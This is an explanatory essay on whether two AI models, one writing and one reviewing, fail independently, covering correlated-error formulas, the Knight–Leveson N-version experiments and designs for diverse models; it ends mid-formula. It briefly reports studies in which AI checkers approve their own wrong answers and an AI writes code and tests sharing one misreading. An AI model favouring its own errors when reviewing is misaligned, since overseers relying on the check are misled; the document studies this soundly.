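# Designing and certifying independence between AI models

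## What does it mean for two AI models to be independent?

Companies that build on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly have one model write an answer and a second model review it. If the second model finds nothing wrong, the answer goes through. The review is useful only if the two models tend to make different mistakes, because a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first will approve bad answers along with good ones. Engineers call the property that makes such a review useful "independence", but they use the word in two senses that are easy to confuse.

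Microsoft sells a product that works this way. As Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains, a GPT model from OpenAI drafts a research report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, a step Microsoft calls Critique. Another mode, Model Council, gives both models the same question and adds a summary of where their answers agree and differ. According to Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026), Microsoft credits Critique with a 13.8% higher score on DRACO, a benchmark of research quality. That score measures the finished reports, so it can't show how often Claude misses the GPT model's mistakes, which a user who relies on the check would also want to know.

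In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use "AI oversight" to mean having language models grade other models' outputs or label their training data. They expect people to rely on it more as models improve, because more capable models' mistakes are harder for people to spot.

### Separate development and failure independence

*Separate development* means that two models were built without shared data, people, code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This is a fact about their history, so an auditor with access to the developers' records could look up which datasets each model was trained on, who worked on it, and which earlier model it started from.

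*Failure independence* means that the chance that both models fail on an input equals the product of their separate failure rates. This is a claim about probabilities over inputs, including inputs neither model has been given yet, so it can't be looked up in a record. The direct way to test it is to run both models on the same inputs and count how often each fails and how often both fail.

People confused separate development with independent failure before language models existed. For decades, engineers have had several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the versions would not all fail at once. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recall that early practitioners used "independence" to mean mainly that the teams did not talk to each other, and that statistical independence of the failures seemed to follow. In *A discussion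 of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) warn that the phrase "independent development" misleads people. They distinguish a project manager's choices, such as using different teams or programming languages, from the effect of those choices on failures, which is hard to predict and which engineers can measure only afterwards.

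Separate development does not guarantee failure independence. Experiments with human programmers showed this in the 1980s, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the best known of them with AI systems that write code. They tested 48 programs, all generated from one specification, on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them should have failed together on about 115 inputs; the count was 429. (The AI systems had overlapping training data, so by the strict definition this was not fully separate development.)

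Failure independence also does not require separate development. For example, a manager might order the second team to avoid the first team's algorithm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such "forced" diversity gives up independence between the developments to lower the correlation between the failures.

The same ambiguity appears in work on AI. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) defines "model independence" as review by a different model, typically from another developer, and adds that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) makes a similar complaint about IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software that calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations could meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model.

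### The joint-failure formula

A *joint failure* occurs when both models are wrong on the same input. To find its probability, score each model 1 on an input where it fails and 0 where it succeeds. The average of model A's scores is A's failure rate, and likewise for B. Multiply the two scores, and the product is 1 only where both fail, so the average of the products is the joint failure rate. Statisticians define covariance as the average of the products minus the product of the averages. Rearranged, that gives:

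P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A, B)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini derive the same equation for a pair of conventional programs. The models' failures are independent when the covariance is zero. If it is positive, the models fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates. It is negative when each model tends to succeed where the other fails.

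Covariances are awkward to compare, because their size depends on how often each model fails. Dividing by the spread of the two failure records gives the *error correlation*, φ. With *a* and *b* for the two failure rates:

φ = Cov(A, B) / √( a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) )

This is the Pearson correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the lists are identical.

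Suppose two checkers examine the same 1,000 flawed answers and each misses 10% of them. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The joint failure rate is then 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.046, so both checkers miss 46 of the answers.

| Relation between the checkers | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 10 | 180 | 810 |
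| Correlated (φ = 0.4) | 46 | 108 | 846 |
| Identical (φ = 1) | 100 | 0 | 900 |

If one checker lets 100 flawed answers through, an independent second checker that misses 10% of flawed answers cuts that to 10, while an identical one leaves it at 100. If the two checkers' errors are correlated at φ = 0.4, the second catches a little over half of the 100. That is useful, but far less than the tenfold reduction you would expect from multiplying the error rates.

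A buyer cannot determine which row applies from the separate error rates. If the buyer knows only that each checker misses 100 of the 1,000, the number that both miss could be anything from 0 to 100. A theorem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* implies that no argument from the separate rates alone can narrow that range.

The covariance also matters more as failures get rarer. Two independent checkers that each miss 0.1% of a million flawed answers would miss about one answer in common, but with φ at 0.4 they would miss about 400 in common.

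φ needs some care, though. It can reach 1 only when the two failure rates are equal. If one checker misses 10% and the other 1%, and the weaker checker also misses everything that the stronger one misses, then the weaker checker adds nothing at all, yet φ is only 0.30. A lowish φ between unequal models is not good news by itself.

Since the formula has two terms, a second model can help by being better as well as by being different. In the example, a second checker that misses 5% instead of 10% brings the joint misses from 46 to about 31 with φ unchanged. An improvement after adding a second model is therefore weak evidence that the two fail independently. In Song's experiment, reviewers searched 30 pieces of AI-written code and text for 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the pieces, in a fresh session, plus one by a top-tier outside model caught 56.7% of the errors, against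 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a stronger reviewer. The study is a small single-author preprint.

### Joint failures and matching errors

The checkers in the example return only "fine" or "flawed", so they agree whenever both miss a flaw. Models that write out answers can be wrong in different ways. A *matching error* occurs when both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. For example, if the two reports in Model Council give different wrong dates for an event, a reader can see that at least one is wrong, but the same wrong date in both would count as agreement.

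Suppose the 1,000 items are now questions, and each model answers 10% of them wrongly, with φ at 0.4. Both models are right on 846 questions and both are wrong on 46. If they give the same wrong answer to all 46, they agree on 892 answers, of which about 5% are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to only a third of the 46, as would be expected from blind guessing among three wrong options, fewer than 2% of the agreed answers are wrong. φ is the same in both cases because, as Goel and colleagues point out in discussing measures of model similarity, a correlation between right-or-wrong records treats two different wrong answers as if they were the same.

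*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures matching errors directly by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. The paper also examines the effect of using one model's answers as the key for grading another. The grader marks a wrong answer correct whenever it made the same mistake.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a version of the problem in software. An AI system misreads a specification, then writes both a program and its tests based on that misreading. The program passes the tests because both contain the same error.

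Which of the two counts matters depends on the set-up. If two systems watch a reactor and either one can shut it down, any joint failure is dangerous because neither system acts. Matching errors are the danger when people accept an answer because two models agree on it.

### A property of a pair, on a given mix of inputs

Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of models rather than of a single model, so the same checker may be independent of one writer and correlated with another. *Verification Mirage* (2026) supports this for the extreme case of a model that checks itself, with an experiment on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the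 analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how easy the errors were to accept. A checker therefore has a separate miss rate for each model whose work it checks, and a supplier could not give a single rate on a data sheet.

Ghanem applies the same reasoning to people. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, even though the reviewer's training and employer haven't changed.

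Independence also depends on the *operational distribution*, the mix of inputs that the models receive in actual use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it the demand profile, and they stress that even a single program's reliability is a property of the program in a particular environment. In the earlier example, two checkers jointly missed 46 of 1,000 flawed answers. If 100 of those 1,000 answers concerned tax law and included all 46 joint misses, the same two checkers would jointly miss 46% of the flawed answers at a firm that asks only about tax, and none at a firm that never asks about it.

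A φ measured on a *probe set* (test items with known answers) applies to real use only to the extent that the probe set resembles real use. Engineers use the term "difficulty function" for the probability that a system produced by a given development process will fail on each input. This probability varies between inputs, so changing the mix of inputs changes how often the models face hard ones.

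### How developers make a language model

Separate development is harder to define for language models than for programs written by two teams, because developers build a model in stages and each stage starts from the previous stage's weights.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then shapes the resulting base model for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may reflect human preferences or come from checks of whether mathematics or code is correct.

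Real training recipes have more steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, says that some of them were pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens (word fragments). A middle phase followed, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. The developers then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations, with a final round aimed at weaknesses they had found in their own evaluations.

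Two models can share any of these stages and differ in the rest. For example, two companies may fine-tune the same base model for different customers, or train their own models from scratch on the same public web pages. Ghanem therefore treats sharing as a matter of degree, and notes that a different vendor usually does not mean different pre-training data. An auditor would need each model's *provenance*, the documented history of its data, parent models, suppliers and training steps, but the public record is often incomplete. Kim and colleagues could identify the base architecture of the open models they studied, but could not do so consistently for the proprietary ones.

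Even a complete history of two models would describe only how they came about, while a user who relies on their agreement needs to know how they fail. For conventional software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded that engineers must measure the level of dependence between failures rather than assume it. But regulators and buyers usually want an answer before a system goes into service, when the mix of inputs it will receive is still partly a guess and the rarest failures have not yet happened. Can anyone use the way two AI models were developed to certify in advance that they will fail independently, or can only their measured errors show this?

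## Why do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

Engineers asked a version of this question about ordinary software in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems already relied on separately written programs. In *N-version programming*, N teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a component called a voter passes on the majority output. With only two programs, a disagreement triggers a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that switched its signals to red whenever its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if the outputs of two programs differed by too much.

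The method was attractive because if three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs did not need to be very good. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

All of this depended on independent failures, which nobody had properly tested. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, said the method's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming efforts would rarely produce similar errors at the same point (quoted in Knight and Leveson, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, 1990).

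### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical reason to doubt the conjecture, even for teams that have no contact.

One model treats a program as a random draw from the many programs that a given development process could have produced, depending on who wrote them and how the work went. The difficulty function θ(x) is the chance that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

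Now draw two programs separately. On one particular input, neither draw affects the other, so the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall joint failure rate, average this over the operational distribution. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, so two programs from the same process will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

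Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and the other 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5.

- Each program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs.
- Independence predicts joint failures on 0.059 × 0.059 = 0.35% of inputs.
- The model gives 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as many.

The extra failures occur because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. If the first program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input is hard, so the second program's probability of failure rises from 5.9% to 43%. The error correlation φ between the two programs is 0.39, even though the teams exchanged nothing.

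Voting helps little here. On a hard input, each program is right half the time, and so is a majority of three such programs. Three programs with a majority vote therefore fail on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 5.9% for a single program and 1.0% for three programs whose failures were independent. If more than half of all possible programs failed on the hard inputs, voting would make the results on those inputs worse. The journal version of Eckhardt and Lee's paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, therefore gives a condition under which several versions are a better choice than one.

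The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* starts from a similar model of redundant hardware, in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The vibration played the same role there as a hard input does for software.

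The model describes an average over all the pairs of programs that a process might produce, and a particular pair can do better or worse. The difficulty function also has to be estimated. You would need many programs from the same process to estimate it for one input, but a real project has two or three.

### Two methods that find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two programs that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes:

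P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this covariance can be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

If the rates are the same as before but no input is hard for both methods, then 10% of inputs are hard for only the first method, 10% are hard for only the second, and 80% are easy for both. The joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11%, about a third of the independent rate.

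The result depends on how far the hard inputs overlap:

| Share of one method's hard inputs that the other also finds hard | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One tenth | 0.35% (the independent rate) |
| None | 0.11% |

To match independence in this example, the two methods must share no more than a tenth of their hard inputs, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and to beat it they must share less. If they share half, they still fail together nearly four times as often as independent methods would. Two methods can therefore be different, and even find mostly different inputs hard, and still fall short of independence.

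A weaker guarantee holds even when the overlap is unknown. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair can't exceed the average of the rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods can't increase joint failures on average. But if method B is much worse than method A, two A programs may still fail together less often than a mixed pair.

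Ghanem uses the same formula for a model that writes code and a model that checks it. One function gives the probability that the writer produces a flaw on a task, and the other gives the probability that the checker misses it. If both probabilities rise with some common difficulty, such as the complexity of the task, their covariance can't be negative, even though writing and checking are different jobs. It could be negative only if the two models struggled with different things.

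Some evidence suggests that negative covariance occurs in practice. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a simple reactor protection program. By switching individual faults on and off, the experimenters measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs coincided far less often than independence predicts. In those pairs, one program's faulty output was always 1 and the other's always 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input. Nobody had planned this, and the same experiment also found pairs that coincided far more often than independence predicts.

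### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Earlier experiments had produced some faults common to several versions, but none had tested independence directly. In two of them, the experimenters accepted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they would have missed any wrong output that both versions produced. Knight (University of Virginia) and Leveson (University of California, Irvine) designed their experiment as a statistical test of independence.

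Knight and Leveson asked students in senior and graduate computer science classes each to write a program from the same specification. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. The students all wrote in Pascal but could choose how to develop their programs. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference books, reasoning that two companies might also use the same textbook.

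Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 for each program, because a shared test might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results. They counted a failure if any result differed from the gold program's or if the program crashed.

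The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson don't report how many such inputs independence predicts, but their failure rates imply about 127, roughly a tenth as many. They calculated that the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a nearly fourfold excess.

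Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to explain by chance. If the programs failed independently at the same rates, three or more would fail together on less than one of the million inputs, on average. In fact, three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. The correlation between their failures (φ) is only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs.

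### Which faults coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers work with limited precision, so the results differed in borderline cases. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

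Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They also asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and found the answers "surprisingly similar". Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this, although a programmer's impression of difficulty is only a rough guide to where the program will fail.

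Similar mistakes explain only some of the shared failures. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report that apparently different logical errors, some in unrelated parts of the programs, also caused correlated failures, because some special cases in the input cause problems in several parts of the solution. A reviewer comparing the source code of two such programs would find two different bugs and might conclude that the programs fail independently.

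Bishop describes another mechanism, called *error masking*, which doesn't require a shared mistake. Suppose that a program's output is true if any one of fifteen conditions is true. If the program gets one condition wrong, the error affects the output only when all the others are false, which depends on the input. Two programs can therefore contain unrelated errors that stay hidden on most inputs and become visible on the same few. If those few make up 1% of inputs, the programs fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

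The launch problem has many calculations of this form. Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for masking, so the tenfold excess may not be typical. But later experiments on problems where little masking was possible also found failures that were not independent.

Ambiguous or incomplete specifications also cause shared failures. In the KFK experiment, which used three versions of a reactor shutdown program, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed nearly all the other faults but few of the specification faults, which several teams are likely to share. Testing can therefore improve each program but leave the programs with more similar faults. Knight and Leveson's plausible explanation, in their 1990 reply, is that the people who write the tests are likely to misunderstand the same things as the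 programmers.

### The critics and the 1990 reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in their reply. (They chose the quotations, so this is the critics' case as their opponents presented it.)

The broadest objection was that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it and had kept the programmers apart in the same way as the UCLA experiments, with some of them also 3,000 miles apart. Their programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. This comparison is limited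 because, as they admit, Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult test cases.

Joseph thought an acceptance test of 200 cases was far too small for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the test only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing. This reply is hard to reconcile with their 1986 paper, which calls the same 200 cases the equivalent of a very elaborate testing process for production software. Their stronger argument was to ask for evidence that more testing would make the failures less correlated. Nobody had any, and in a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

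The critics also cited their own later experiment at UCLA, which produced six versions of a flight control program in six languages. The programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independent failures. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the six programs had little room to differ.

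Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson count a three-version system as failing whenever two of its programs fail (a joint failure), but Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if the two make similar errors (a matching error). Knight and Leveson answered that the purpose of voting is to keep a service running, and a system that can't produce an answer has failed. That is right for an aircraft that must keep flying, but Joseph's definition is closer to what matters for the Swedish railway, which could turn its signals red. The choice of definition may not have made much difference in this experiment, because Knight and Leveson got the same outcome when they repeated the vote on each of the 241 results separately, as the critics had suggested.

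Critics also objected to the small size of the problem and the use of students, but both objections apply equally to the UCLA experiments. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience, and this participant's program still had failures in common with one by a Virginia student who had none.

The most useful evidence came from outside both groups' original experiments. Eckhardt and colleagues, including Kelly, used 20 programs that teams at four universities had developed by a method close to UCLA's (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). According to Knight and Leveson, they also found that the failures were not independent.

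The critics were partly right that careful development helps. Bishop reports that a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell used a stricter process and much more testing, and the resulting programs had far fewer faults overall and fewer similar faults across programs.

### How much redundancy helped

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one program, and they say that their result may or may not extend to others. They also write that it "does not mean that N-version programming does not work". Many people on both sides of the debate thought they were claiming more than this.

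Their data show that combining programs considerably reduced failures. The average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while majority votes among groups of three failed on about 40, roughly an eighteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on only about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have underestimated the resulting failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

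The benefit also varied between experiments. Bishop puts the average improvement from three versions at a factor of about 13 in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, or 58 counting the voter's ability to correct errors. For Eckhardt and colleagues' programs he gives a factor of 4, but the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30 for the same experiment.

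## How could independence be designed into AI models?

Most proposals for making AI models fail independently adapt N-version programming. They still involve running several systems on the same task, but they change what should differ between those systems, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training rather than from hand-written code, as a conventional program's does.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, would have several models work on each critical decision and act only when enough of them agree. The models should differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware and training data, and ideally come from several vendors. The numbers come from distributed computing, where a group of computers can tolerate f arbitrarily faulty members if it has at least 3f + 1 members. A designer therefore needs four models to tolerate one faulty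 one, and seven to tolerate two. But if one misconception makes two of the four fail together, the guarantee no longer holds. The voting scheme relies on differences between the models and can't create them.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying the development tools, architectures and training data, and warns designers not to assume that failures will be independent. *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components* (Kharchenko and Odarushchenko, 2024) gives a similar list and adds that classifying the kinds of diversity available for AI is a separate research task.

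CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has a catalogue of design patterns that *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) compiled from a literature review. In one pattern, *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, different models do the same task, and the system accepts either the majority answer or only a unanimous one. Another, *Homogeneous Redundancy*, uses identical components, such as the two AI chips in a Tesla computer. Identical copies can reveal a hardware fault in one of them, but if the model makes an error on an input, both copies will probably make the same error.

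The main designs separate different things:

| Design | Common cause it should remove | Main cost | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint training data | Errors learned from the same texts | Each model gives up useful data | Misconceptions present in both collections |
| Separate teams | One team's mistakes and habits | A second team, and perhaps second suppliers | Often the specification |
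| Different architectures | Weaknesses in how one kind of model handles its input | A second design, possibly a weaker one | Often the training data |
| Different training objectives | Pressure towards the same errors | Some accuracy, and sometimes separate development | Errors in the answer key |
| Checkers that are not learned models | Errors absorbed in training | Precise rules, which cover only some faults | The specification |

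### Disjoint training data

If two models learn from different texts, an error in one text can't directly reach both. "Different texts" can mean three things, each stricter than the one before:

- *No shared documents*: no text appears in both collections.
- *No shared sources*: no website, publisher or database contributes to both.
- *No shared claims*: no factual claim appears in both.

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a small design of the first kind. The experimenters split 60,000 training images into two halves and trained one network on each, using the same architecture. Each network was slightly weaker on its own because it had only half the examples.

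Another limitation of a random split is that both networks come from the same development process. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, they therefore have the same difficulty function, meaning that both have the same probability of failing on any given input. To give them different difficulty functions, the developer has to make the halves different in kind, for example by taking them from different sources.

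Even separate sources can contain the same misconception. Suppose one model learns from English travel guides and another from Dutch newspapers. The two collections share no documents or publishers, but both could repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both models would then give the same wrong answer when asked about it.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models from competing firms misjudged the same features of the world's writing systems. The paper attributes this to the web, from which all four learn, and says that they do not share training data "in any direct sense". But the firms may well have collected many of the same pages, so this case can't show how many of the shared errors would remain if the models learned from separate documents.

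A repeated misconception may also be harder for a model to overcome than scattered errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments on small models whose training data contained equal amounts of right and wrong answers. The models preferred the right answer in 47% of comparisons when all the wrong answers followed one false rule, and in 86% when the wrong answers were divided among five false rules. If large models behave similarly, training two models on separate documents protects least against widely repeated misconceptions, which are also the errors most likely to appear in both sets of documents.

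The third level would remove those misconceptions, but two models with no claims in common would share no knowledge, so neither could review the other's work. A developer wants two collections that share no *false* claims. To build them, the developer would have to know which claims are false, and could then just delete those claims from both.

#### Is there enough data for two strong models?

Openly licensed text gives a partial test, because its sources are comparatively easy to trace. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the Common Pile (2025) contains 8 terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text, and its developers trained two language models on it, called Comma. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens. This is well within the paper's typical range for language models of 200 billion to 20 trillion, but only about a tenth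 of the 22 trillion that K2-Horizon's developers used for pre-training.

A developer can train one language model on openly licensed text alone, but training two independent models this way is harder. Common Corpus and another open collection each have about 2 trillion tokens, but they probably overlap, since both draw on the limited supply of text that is free to use. Open licences also make overlap with other models' training data more likely, because anyone may train on the same text.

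Two large training datasets with no documents in common look feasible. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most language models draw on, contains more than 100 trillion tokens. Half of that is over twice the size of K2-Horizon's pre-training data, although developers discard much of the archive as duplicate or poor text. Because the same article often appears on several sites, developers would have to compare the texts themselves, not just their addresses, to keep the datasets separate.

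Separating sources limits the models more, because only one of them could learn from Wikipedia, or from any particular medical database. Some subjects have only one authoritative source. A country has one tax code, for example, and two models that answer tax questions both need to know it.

Training models on different languages would reduce the overlap in their data, but most languages have far less text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text so far, which has about 155 billion tokens, below the typical range. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch model, supplemented their open collection with private material. Publishers licensed some of it specifically to the project. Such material is easier to keep out of a second model because a rival can't simply download it,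 but outsiders can't easily inspect it.

### Separate teams

Separate staff, separate specifications and separate suppliers are three different arrangements, and a project can have one without the others.

*Separate staff* should stop one person's mistake from reaching both models. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) applies a version of this to the training software. The experimenters implemented the same fine-tuning procedure twice, on separate sets of software, and compared the two at several levels, from individual calculations to the full training run. Of the 17 faults in the study, the one with the largest effect on the trained model was in how the software presented the training data to the model, not in the numerical calculations. A second implementation can expose such a fault, but it can't expose a bad choice in the procedure itself, because both implementations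 follow it.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend dividing staff differently, so that one team develops the model and another tests it. This stops developers from being the only judges of their own work, but it doesn't produce a second model.

A manager can also force the teams to differ. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes Kelly's distinction between this "enforced" diversity and the "random" diversity of teams that work as they like. Teams left alone may produce language models with little diversity, since they would probably choose similar architectures and train on the same public web pages.

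*Separate specifications* address mistakes in the instructions that both teams follow. For a language model, those instructions include policies on how it should behave, guidelines for people who label training examples, and criteria for rewarding its answers.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) automates part of this for software. An AI model translates a task description into two different formal languages, in which each requirement has an exact meaning, and the system looks for translations that are equivalent. The hope is that two wrong translations will rarely be wrong in the same way. In the paper's tests, pairs of wrong specifications had the same meaning somewhat less often when they were written in different languages. But if the task description omits a requirement, two faithful translations will both omit it.

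Two teams could write their own descriptions from scratch, but then some disagreements between the models would not indicate an error. If one team's policy requires a medical warning and the other's doesn't, the models will give different answers even when both work as intended.

*Separate suppliers* means that the teams also obtain their data, labels, starting models and computing from different companies. The simplest way to do this is to buy two finished models from different vendors. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting information from historical documents, requires pairing models from different providers, such as Llama and Claude, "to ensure distinct training data distributions". The system automatically accepts any label on which the two models agree, and people resolve the disagreements. However, a buyer cannot know that the training data are distinct, because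 the buyer chooses the providers but usually not their data.

### Different architectures and inputs

Some of a model's weaknesses come from its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into an output. For example, most language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes questions about individual letters harder for them. A second model that processes text the same way may share this difficulty, even if it learned from different documents.

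For a given task, deVadoss and Artzt suggest combining a neural network with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, or with a system of hand-written rules. This is practical for narrow decisions, such as whether a car should brake. But a decision tree can't write a research report, so designers who want a second opinion on long text mostly have to choose between language models.

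Researchers working on N-version machine learning vary the inputs as well as the models. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts NV-DNN, in which several neural networks process the same input, with work by Wen and Machida on three-model systems that also use varied inputs. For instance, a car approaching a sign could give each network a different camera frame, so that a reflection in one frame would not mislead all three. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics for assessing combinations of models that locate objects in images.

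Designers can also make the systems' inputs more separate by giving each system a different sensor. On the modified golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues studied, one system measured distance with a stereo camera and another with lidar, which uses laser light. Two systems can't form a majority if they disagree, so the cart relied mainly on the lidar and used the camera as a check. *Double Triangle Annotation* suggests pairing conventional text-recognition software with a language model that can read images, and describes their errors as "structurally disjoint". That seems too strong, since a badly smudged page could cause errors in both.

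An update may remove differences of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified internet traffic as clean or as an attack. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but its answers on 784 of the 170,603 test items changed from right to wrong. If a network had been compensating for another system's failures on such items, both would fail on them after retraining, even though the network's average score had improved.

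### Different training objectives

Developers can also train models together and penalise them for making the same errors. Bloomfield and colleagues include the training objective among the things that designers can vary. For models that predict numbers, a well-known method is *negative correlation learning*. Suppose two models' errors are e_A and e_B, and the system uses the average of their predictions. Its squared error is:

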